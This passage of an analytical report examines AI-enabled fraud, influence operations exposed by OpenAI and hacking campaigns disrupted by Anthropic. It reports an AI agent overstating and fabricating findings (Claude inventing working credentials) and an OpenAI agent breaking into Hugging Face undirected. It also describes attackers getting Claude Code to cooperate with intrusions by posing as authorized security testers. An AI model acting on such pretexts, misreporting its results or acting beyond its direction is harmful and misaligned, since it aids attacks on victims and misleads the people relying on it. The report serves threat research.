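| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

Losses grew fastest in two years before generative AI was in wide use. The pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom probably explain much of that growth. AI may well be adding to losses now, since a 26% rise on a large base is still $4 billion of extra losses. But the year chatbots arrived doesn't stand out from this column alone.

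The victims have not changed much either. People aged 60 and over suffered 39% of AI-related losses in 2025, close to their 37% share of all losses. Cryptocurrency was involved in about three quarters of AI-related losses by value, and the FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment fraud largely to organized groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers. We would expect this pattern if established groups had added AI to their existing fraud operations.

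Adoption is therefore the best explanation for the organized part of AI fraud, with two qualifications. First, OpenAI describes the first Cambodian romance scam it reported as a newly established operation, so at least one group seems to have had AI from early on. Romance scams predate AI, but the case for adoption would weaken if many such groups appeared. Second, the number of lone fraudsters may also be growing, and neither the FBI nor the AIID can reliably tell them apart from gangs. Progression has the least support, because none of the known hoaxers or image-makers appears among the fraudsters.

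AI could eventually make these groups smaller. A reader commenting on Schneier's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's Cambodian case, hoped that crime syndicates would switch to AI agents and stop kidnapping people to type messages. Date Bait had already given its first receptionist's job to a chatbot. A syndicate that replaced its captive workers with AI would hold fewer people and give police fewer buildings to raid, but it could keep stealing at the same rate.

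## Covert influence operations found by OpenAI

Covert influence operations, in which people hide who they are to sway public opinion, have no total comparable to a scam's takings. OpenAI has been banning the ChatGPT accounts behind such operations and publishing its findings since May 2024. By October 2026 it had exposed 30 operations, or about one a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI has rated many of them on the same six-point scale, so its takedown reports are the closest thing to a comparable series on AI-assisted propaganda.

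This series includes only coordinated operations, so it can't show whether pranksters become propagandists. It is more useful for examining whether the groups existed before they used AI and whether their material now spreads further.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, then head of investigations at Graphika, proposed the Breakout Scale in a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The scale rates how far propaganda spreads beyond the accounts that planted it, whereas counts of fake accounts or posts measure the propagandists' effort.

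1. Category 1: Fake accounts post the rumor on one platform, and hardly anyone outside their own circle responds.
2. Category 2: The rumor reaches several communities on one platform, or the operators post it on several platforms and few real people pick it up.
3. Category 3: Several communities on several platforms pass it around.
4. Category 4: A newspaper or broadcaster carries it.
5. Category 5: A politician or celebrity takes it up.
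6. Category 6: The city shuts off the water, or a crowd attacks the waterworks.

An operation can get a high rating even if nobody believed its story. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) treats fact-checks and official denials as signs that a campaign has broken through, so a false story can get a higher rating while journalists are refuting it. OpenAI also usually rates an operation by its most successful material, so one politician's remark can put the whole operation in Category 5 even if thousands of its posts were ignored.

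Nimmo is now the principal investigator on OpenAI's threat intelligence team, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025). Employing the scale's inventor should help the company apply it consistently. It also means that OpenAI is rating cases it found itself, and outsiders rarely see enough of the evidence to check the ratings.

### Ratings from 2024 to 2026

| Reported | Operation | Suspected origin | What AI did | Category |
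|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations, including China's Spamouflage and the Israeli company STOIC | Russia (two), China, Iran, Israel | Mostly wrote posts and comments | None above 2 |
| June 2025 | VAGue Focus | China | Wrote posts and biographies for fake analysts, translated messages | Low end of 2 |
| February 2026 | Trolling Stone | Several countries, including Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay | Wrote and translated articles, wrote comments | Low end of 4 |
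| February 2026 | No Bell | Russia | Wrote long articles and Facebook posts | Low end of 4 |
| February 2026 | Fish Food | Russia | Wrote batches of posts, made videos, edited sales pitches | Top of 3 |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | China | Wrote short comments, drew cartoons | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Wrote posts promoting a think tank | Low end of 3 |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | Mostly wrote internal reports, plus some fakes | 5 |
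| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran | Polished articles, wrote pitches and comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

The ratings for 2024 come from Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, and the countries of origin come from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel*. The next row comes from OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025), and the rating for the Burke Institute comes from Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

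The table covers 13 of the 30 operations. The other 17 include some that OpenAI never rated and several from late 2024 and 2025, so yearly averages would be meaningless.

Reach appears to have jumped. None of the six operations listed for 2024 and 2025 got past Category 2, while four of the seven from 2026 reached Category 4 or 5. Two operations had already received Category 4 ratings in February 2026, which CyberScoop overlooked when it described the two October cases as the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI had reported. Operations had also planted articles before 2026. OpenAI's February 2025 report described a Chinese operation that got Spanish-language articles into Latin American news outlets.

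An operation can also reach Category 4 with very little news coverage. The people behind Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom Argentine police had arrested as an alleged cult leader. Annoyed by an article about him in the Argentine edition of *Rolling Stone*, they left complaints under the magazine's Facebook and Instagram posts about music. Their own Facebook pages typically had a few hundred followers. OpenAI still placed the operation at the low end of Category 4 because a few regional news sites ran its articles.

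No Bell's most successfully published author was "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name, some on established African news sites, but no credible evidence that he exists. His photograph also appears on the profile of a St. Petersburg law student.

A user in the Fish Food operation had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most successful had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Since ChatGPT wrote all the tweets from the same prompt, the difference in views almost certainly came from the accounts rather than the text.

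After comparing its 30 cases, OpenAI concluded that operations that get their material into real media tend to reach further than those relying on fake social media accounts. That is plausible but partly true by definition, because operations are rated Category 4 for getting into the news.

### The data center complaints

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China. OpenAI named the first "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators were probably the social media team of a private technology company that worked for provincial governments.

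The operators posed as ordinary Americans on X and complained that AI data centers were raising household electricity bills. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about capacity auctions, which set the price of keeping enough power plants available, and posted them next to links to real news stories. They had it write code to automate logins on several platforms. They also asked it to polish their work reports, which discussed backup accounts, Facebook advertising and ways to avoid looking coordinated.

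The team also invented Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers and clerks, who urged a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about the country's failings. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a dissident better known as Teacher Li.

These operations drew almost no attention. OpenAI found no meaningful breakout, although it did not rate Data Center Bandwagon separately. The Category 1 rating in its June report applies to the second group, Tech and Tariffs, whose operators requested cartoons of President Trump and specified that Xi Jinping must not appear. Category 1 seems about right for the data center posts too, or Category 2 if the team's accounts on other platforms count.

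The operation was well organized but had almost no audience. A contractor with government clients and a dedicated team fits both levels 3 and 4 of organization. It was misuse because the operators invented identities. Their claims were not obviously false, since they drew on real reporting and Americans were already arguing about data centers and power prices.

OpenAI has a stake in that argument because its products run in data centers. Accounts connected to Tech and Tariffs had also spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI acknowledged that the debate was legitimate and that neither campaign had shifted opinion. Even so, it gave two operations that few people saw a report of their own, which it probably would not have done if they had focused on an issue unrelated to its business.

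### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI discovered the most extensive organization in the series through one ChatGPT account. Its user was linked to Chinese law enforcement and wanted help editing status reports on "cyber special operations", the reports' term for covert campaigns against critics of the Communist Party at home and abroad.

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The requested plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, accusations of far-right sympathies, and an effort to turn anger toward American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead anyway.

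OpenAI then looked for traces of the campaign. Its investigators searched for a hashtag mentioned in the report, which translates as "right-wing symbiont", and found it in small quantities on X, the blogging site Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv. The most popular meme they found on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four. The user said that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

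The rest of the status reports described something far larger. The user claimed that 300 operators worked on influence in one province alone and that other provinces had equivalent teams. Their reports listed more than 100 tactics, among them:

- filing false complaints to get dissidents' accounts suspended
- creating impostor accounts on Bluesky before the dissidents themselves could join
- posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their statements had broken the law
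- forging documents from a US county court to persuade a platform to remove an account
- putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulating photographs of them

OpenAI could not verify all of the user's claims, and an official writing to superiors has reason to exaggerate, but some of the claims check out. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was alive. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported a wave of such false death notices in August 2023. Investigators followed another claim to a website that OpenAI had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a network that Meta had attributed in August 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

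One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or under 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI gave the operations no Breakout rating, and the scale would suit them badly because it measures how widely a message spreads, while a threat to a dissident's family can work even if only one person receives it.

AI played a supporting role in the activity OpenAI could observe. The user edited paperwork with ChatGPT, and the user's province claimed to have experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese models that can run on private machines. The refusal in October 2025 delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most. The operation had hundreds of staff and a false-obituary campaign dating from 2023, so this is a case of an existing organization adopting AI.

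### Dark Clark

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two operations. OpenAI placed the first, Dark Clark, in Category 5, higher than any operation it had exposed before.

Dark Clark's operators worked in Russia, where OpenAI doesn't allow access to ChatGPT, so they connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and they also meddled in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia.

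Their main asset was the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on Latin America's Indian diaspora and the region's relations with India. The operators invented a leader for it, "Mia Clark", and used her name to recruit people in Latin America, who interviewed experts and wrote reports. According to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, the center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the employees seem to have worked in good faith, unaware that Russians were paying them.

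Real people did the research, so the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unidentified superior. According to CyberScoop, these reports covered pay scales, hiring and dismissals, which is why OpenAI thinks the Russians ran the center rather than merely watching it. Dark Clark is therefore at level 4, though, unusually, some members did not know which organization they were in.

The operators also used ChatGPT for a smaller number of fakes, such as supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In one clip, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The Bolivian government had to deny it.

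None of those clips produced the Category 5. That came from a stunt in Peru, which NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes:

1. In May 2026, the operators claimed, they emailed schools in the name of Lima's regional education authority and told them to hold events about Ukraine.
2. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews.
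3. At least one school held such an event, according to the Peruvian outlet Extra.
4. A Polish news site reported on it.
5. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting a ban on entry for people who professed support for Bandera.

The stunt required a false email address and a good understanding of what angers Polish nationalists, so a Russian propagandist could have done it in 2010. The rating is fair under the scale's rules, but it measures how far the operation got and shows very little about what AI contributed.

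OpenAI confirmed that the articles appeared, but warned that the operators' claims about their impact were unreliable because the operators had taken credit for things they had nothing to do with. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators were using AI as a shortcut at work, as many people do, and that doing so helped get them caught.

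Dark Clark may descend from the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman who died in 2023. He ran the Wagner mercenary group and the Internet Research Agency, which tried to influence the 2016 US election. A successor to his influence network, known as Politology or La Compania, has since come under Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to leaked documents that the journalism group Forbidden Stories published in February 2026.

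Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organization. Lautman notes that they also claimed credit for stunts that investigators had linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. But a rival group might also research Politology and claim credit for its work, and OpenAI did not determine whether the two were linked. A separate investigation found that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions in the Central African Republic, but it did not connect those accounts to Dark Clark.

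### Seven invented journalists

OpenAI named the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines. Its operators made up seven writers, mostly with American biographies, and pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict under their names to small and medium-sized outlets. They prompted ChatGPT in Persian and had it polish long articles in English and draft the emails to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or republished under the seven names in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers.

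The busiest fake author may have been "Ervin B. Hoskins", whose column warning about the consequences of war ran in a small Florida newspaper, according to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026). Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the seven fake authors. Hoskins also appeared on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, but only in its community section, where anyone can post without staff review. The total of almost 100 therefore includes articles that editors accepted, republished copies, and at least some posts that no editor had to approve.

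One of the names, "Michael Harrison", had already attracted attention in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign on its platforms, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a company running influence campaigns for hire, which would put it at level 3, but could not identify the company.

The articles, which ran in established publications, received a Category 4 rating. The same operators used the same chatbot to generate batches of social media comments for their own accounts, but these drew little response and received a Category 2 rating.

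Earlier Iranian operations had mostly published in places they controlled. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) traced articles made with ChatGPT to five websites and comments to more than a dozen fake personas on X. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes a handful of accounts that supplied content to STORM-2035 and another known Iranian network. OpenAI has not linked either network to Bogus Bylines, so although methods changed among Iranian operators, this may not be one group changing its approach.

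### How different from the pre-AI age?

OpenAI said the two October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The resemblance is close in Dark Clark's case. NPR reports that OpenAI likened the Social Research Center to Peace Data, a fake news outlet that people linked to the Internet Research Agency set up in 2020. Peace Data hired real freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for.

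Influence operations also had this kind of reach six years before ChatGPT. During the 2016 campaign, Donald Trump Jr. and other people close to his father shared posts from an Internet Research Agency account that posed as Tennessee Republicans. That would be Category 5 under Nimmo's definitions.

OpenAI had made the same point a year earlier about hackers and scammers as well as propagandists. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion here too, but the details of the influence cases mostly support it.

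The remark fits the Iranian operation less well. Linvill thought AI had given its operators more than a shortcut because it produced English that editors accepted as authentic, something an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to do a few years ago. According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists*, OpenAI said AI had given malicious actors more scale and efficiency, and better language and editing.

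There is little sign that AI increased the operation's scale. The almost 100 Bogus Bylines articles date from July 2025 to October 2026, which works out to six or seven a month, or about one a month for each invented writer. A single competent freelancer could produce that many. AI helped with fluency, letting Persian speakers pass as American columnists. Poor English used to be one of the main ways an editor could spot them.

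OpenAI is therefore right about organization, since these groups have the same kinds of offices, payrolls, contractors and middle managers as earlier ones. But its remark understates the change in who can write for a foreign editor.

### What never reaches the series

The most AI-heavy work may be happening on models that OpenAI can't see. In the campaign against Takaichi, for example, one Pixiv account labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and none seem to have come from OpenAI's models. A propagandist who uses ChatGPT for memos and a private model for forgeries would look to OpenAI like someone who barely uses AI, which would make the pre-AI comparison seem more accurate than it is.

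Operators also move between companies. OpenAI worked out that an operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 was run by an actor OpenAI had banned the year before. Counting discoveries by company would therefore count the same actor twice.

OpenAI also does not list the operations it left out or explain why it omitted them. An operation targeting OpenAI or an American election is more newsworthy than one about a provincial election in a country few of its readers follow. The table lists no American operators, which could mean that few exist, that OpenAI has not found them, or that it has not written about them.

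Better detection could also raise the ratings by itself. OpenAI knew about the Peruvian school stunt because someone described it in a ChatGPT memo. An equally successful operation discussed only by phone would not appear in the series. As investigators get better at tracing prompts to newspaper articles in Ghana or Argentina, more operations will be rated Category 4 even if propagandists plant no more articles than before.

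Outside evidence supports the existence of many of these operations, but rarely their ratings. Microsoft had described some of the STORM-2035 websites before OpenAI did, and a tip from Meta started the No Bell investigation. In the Burke Institute case, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that OpenAI had accused Russian users of promoting a supposedly Israeli think tank with misattributed research. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* then checked the think tank's list of affiliates. The list included at least three current or former experts of the Council, an American foreign policy institute, and none of them had heard of the think tank.

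The series gives good evidence that existing groups adopted AI tools, because other organizations had documented several of the groups before these tools became common. It gives weak evidence that AI-assisted propaganda is reaching more people. The ratings rose in 2026, but the list is partial, OpenAI was learning where to look, and the rise came more from articles and a school event than from anything a model wrote.

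### The midterm advertisements

The largest organized use of AI in politics in 2026 was open advertising. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the US midterm elections in November, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). Republican-affiliated groups bought about 90% of them. The ratio is less alarming than it sounds because it implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000, but the 2026 sum is still large. The most ambitious campaign that the Fish Food operators priced for a client in Africa would have cost up to $600,000 a year, less than a three-hundredth as much.

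Campaign committees and political groups have staff, budgets and specialists, so all of these advertisements would count as level 4 if they were misuse. Most were lawful, and political groups generally have to name themselves in advertisements they pay for. The advertisements could still be misuse, because people can deceive one another legally and under their own names.

The advertisements have to be judged individually. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) describes a range from AI pictures used in place of stock footage to deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose it.

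A better test of deception than a missing label is whether an advertisement would leave a reasonable viewer with a false belief about a real person or event, and whether its makers intended that. A viewer who sees an unlabeled AI picture of a wheat field behind a slogan loses nothing, because nobody thinks the particular field matters. Even a labeled advertisement may mislead viewers if it shows a candidate appearing to say something the candidate never said and the label is in small type.

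By that standard, the Texas monologue counts as a level 4 case of misuse unless its makers made the fabrication obvious to viewers, while the wheat field doesn't count as misuse. Adding all $187 million to the record would make organized misuse appear to surge in the autumn of 2026, mostly because campaign offices had found a cheaper source of pictures.

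## Hacking operations found by Anthropic

Dark Clark needed paid workers, and China's "cyber special operations" needed hundreds of staff, with or without a chatbot. Hacking could need fewer people, because hackers do most of their work at a keyboard, where an AI agent can do it too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed accounts of hackers trying this. Its investigators can see what a user told Claude to do inside a victim's network, which the victim almost never can.

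### One extortionist, 17 organizations

The lead case in Anthropic's August 2025 *Threat Intelligence Report* is an extortionist the company calls GTG-2002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for anyone it has caught abusing AI, so the "group" may be one person. GTG-2002 used Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands as well as write them, and may have attacked at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

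The extortionist gave Claude Code standing instructions and a cover story about authorized security tests. Claude helped decide how to get into networks, worked inside them, sorted the stolen files and studied the victims' finances to suggest ransom amounts. The extortionist threatened to publish the files, whereas ransomware gangs typically lock up a victim's computers. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin and were occasionally higher, and Anthropic does not mention any payments.

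Anthropic concluded that "a single operator can achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team" with AI's help. Jacob Klein, who heads its threat intelligence team, was slightly more cautious in an interview with The Verge. He said that a sophisticated actor could now do alone what would otherwise have required "maybe a team", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. This doesn't establish whether a beginner could have done the same, and Anthropic gives no measure of how skilled this operator was.

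GTG-2002 is at level 1, although 17 linked break-ins with one aim certainly make a campaign.

The August report also described someone selling AI-generated ransomware, which is level 3. In a level 4 case, North Korean operatives were using Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at technology companies, to raise money for the regime's weapons programs. The scheme used to depend on extensive technical training, but Anthropic thought these operatives could no longer manage basic technical tasks or professional messages without AI. Web development and general programming made up 87% of their activity, so most of it would have looked like any other developer's work.

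Levels 1, 3 and 4 were all present in August. The headlines alone suggested escalation because they featured a lone extortionist in August and a government's hackers in November.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

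The group had built a system around Claude Code that could work on several targets at once and pick up where it left off days later. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of a security firm. The work on each target was divided as follows:

1. A person chose the target.
2. Claude scouted it and looked for weaknesses.
3. A person reviewed the findings and approved the attack.
4. Claude broke in and looked around.
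5. A person authorized the use of stolen credentials to go further.
6. Claude extracted data and sorted it by its value to intelligence analysts.
7. A person decided what to keep.

Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. It inferred the percentage from the volume, speed and pattern of requests, so the figure is rough. In one of the report's worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. People supplied only about 3% to 5% of the working time in those examples, below the 10% to 20% of the work that Anthropic credits to them overall. The time they spent choosing targets and setting up the system may explain the difference. Either way, the percentage measures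 labor, so it understates the responsibility of someone who takes two minutes to approve an attack on a government agency.

GTG-1002 belongs at level 4. The best evidence, from Anthropic's report, is that the hackers seem to have handed their access to other teams after the first break-in. The operation's thirty targets would not be enough to place it there, since GTG-2002 may have reached 17 targets working alone.

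### How much of GTG-1002 to believe

Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings during the operation and sometimes made them up. Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The hackers had to check all its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic also overstated Claude's speed in its first summary, which gave it as thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

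*Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (Ars Technica, 2025) reported that outside researchers were unimpressed. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could get them to do. The independent researcher Kevin Beaumont said the hackers weren't "inventing something new". The article added that Anthropic had not detailed its evidence, that most of the attacks had failed, and that older methods might have succeeded more often.

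The academics quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* were less dismissive. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen thought the operation was a hybrid, closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the autonomy was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and NYU, called the attacks trivial but said the AI's role in coordinating them was frightening. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

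Tentler's doubt about what AI can do now looks wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing it there, so an agent can chain together the steps of a real intrusion. That doesn't prove that GTG-1002's agents did so ten months earlier with weaker models. The complaint about evidence still holds, because nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check the 80% to 90% figure.

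The low success rate is a weaker objection. If an attempt takes a few minutes of the attacker's attention, a handful of successes in 30 may be worth the effort, particularly when the targets are governments and large technology companies. There is also no figure for how a human team would have done against the same targets.

The dispute over how much Claude did autonomously matters more for estimating the danger of AI agents than for judging escalation. A state-sponsored group that hands access to other teams is at level 4 whether Claude did half the work or 90% of it.

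### The 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show a trend, so Anthropic's researchers also examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026 (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). From all the accounts banned in that time, the researchers chose ones with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of what attackers do at each stage of an intrusion.

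The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. They added the three parts instead of multiplying them so that a zero on one would not make the whole score zero. Someone who writes working malware but has no known victim still gets a score above zero, as does a naive user who produces something dangerous by accident. The researchers say the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

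The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. If each half contained about 416 accounts, chance alone would almost never produce a gap that big.

The users' requests changed much less. Requests related to phishing, the fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords, fell by 8.6%, and requests to build malware and other tools fell by 12%. Work inside breached systems grew. Looking up which user accounts exist on a network rose by 8.9%, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Guru and colleagues describe this as a subtle shift. The typical account used Claude for 16 different techniques in both halves of the year. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, the activity most closely tied to high scores.

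A modest change in behavior therefore accompanied a large change in risk. Guru and colleagues think more users, including those with little skill, are going beyond preparation and putting Claude to work in live operations. They also concede that better detection may have contributed. There are other possible contributors:

- The line between low and medium risk must run near the middle of the pack, since a third of the accounts were above it in one half and just over half in the other. Accounts probably bunch there, so a small rise in typical scores would carry many of them across.
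- One part of the score is the model's contribution. Claude improved during the year, so the same person making the same request in February 2026 could score higher than in April 2025.
- The researchers needed detailed records. Long sessions in which an agent works through a network leave more detail than a single request for a phishing email, and investigators may have become better at finding them.

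The fall in phishing means only that phishing made up a smaller share of what these banned users did with Claude. Criminals can get fluent emails from almost any model, including free ones that run on their own computers, so they may have no reason to risk an Anthropic account.

The study does not address how organized the attackers were. It treats each account as an "actor", although a gang can hold many accounts and several friends can share one. The researchers say the sample also cannot show that more people are hacking with AI, because they selected accounts for the quality of the records. The study's most useful finding for judging escalation is that a user's technical sophistication was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, with a correlation of 0.28 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. GTG-1002 scored 100, yet it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk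 accounts. It stood out because its operators had built a system to link those techniques together.

### Four operations from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released on September 10, covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible for four of its hacking cases range from an intelligence service to one angry individual.

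| Who | Aim and main targets | Reported reach | What ran with little human input | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group, GTG-20006 | Intelligence on Ukraine, European governments and drone makers | More than 20 organizations targeted | Reworking its tools when security products caught them | 4 |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, GTG-50014 | Data to sell or hold for ransom | About 200 organizations through one breached software supplier | Nearly all the work in one large theft of login tokens | 3, possibly 4 |
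| Team in Changsha, China, including two undergraduates, GTG-10007 | Unknown software flaws, foreign government information | Roughly 50 organizations targeted | Searching for flaws and collecting documents while the owners were away | Probably 4 |
| French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029 | Exposing people linked to a political movement | 42 organizations targeted, at least 14 entered | Much of the scouting and checking, by a set of agents | 1 |

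The Russian case has the best outside support. Anthropic's attribution matches earlier reporting on Midnight Blizzard, also known as Cozy Bear, which Western governments identify with Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft, which had different evidence, had already described part of the operation, in which the hackers compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests connected with Ukraine. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that Microsoft linked the activity to a branch of the same group.

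The group stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days using Claude to work out how the product was built. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. Its staff intervened mostly to improve the automated workflows. Cozy Bear was already breaking into American political organizations a decade ago, so this is a case of an established hacking group adopting AI.

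The ShinyHunters affiliates are harder to assign to a level. ShinyHunters is a brand under which criminals have stolen and sold large collections of data since about 2020. One French-speaking affiliate checked 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in them. The same person ran a shop for stolen payment cards, which puts at least that part of the operation at level 3. Another affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours. In a third case, the attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

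Anthropic acknowledges that the affiliates seemed disparate and used their own tools, but concludes from their methods and goals that they belonged to one operation. That inference is shaky, because Anthropic argues in the same report that spies, thieves and a hacktivist all now work in much the same way. If methods are converging, similar methods are poor evidence of a shared boss, and shared money or victims would be better evidence.

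Anthropic reported that two of the Changsha team's operators were undergraduates. One of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* made the team sound like a student project by calling it an "exploit foundry run by Chinese undergraduates". The team's automated search produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month, and 13 agents collected public military and government material on a schedule.

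Anthropic calls this espionage but does not tie it to a Chinese agency. It says the operators did hands-on work only against victims in China, although they obtained citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency, presumably through one of the automated workflows. It would be strange for a state spy unit to attack shops and schools in its own country, but contractors or students building a portfolio might. Level 4 is likely because the operators shared tools and records, but their employer, if they had one, is unknown.

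The hacktivist targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one campaign platform, then put much of the stolen material on a dark web site where anyone could look up people connected with the movement by name. The search also drew on tens of millions of rows of data from older breaches, some of it medical. Anthropic attributes the whole site to one person.

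The report measures these cases by uplift, which Anthropic divides into speed, scale and depth. Measuring uplift properly would require knowing what the same people would have done without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic says that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, but it gives no earlier case for comparison. The evidence is strongest for scale, because the logs show many targets being handled at once. It is weaker for speed, because skilled hackers were quick before AI, and a three-hour break-in means little unless we know how long the same group used to take.

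Anthropic cautions that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and made money from them. It adds that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so an automated attack is not necessarily more serious.

### When one person looks like a team

The hacktivist, working alone, got into at least 14 organizations, while the state-backed GTG-1002 got into a handful. The number of victims is a poor measure of an attacker's size, partly because political parties' websites are easier to break into than technology giants.

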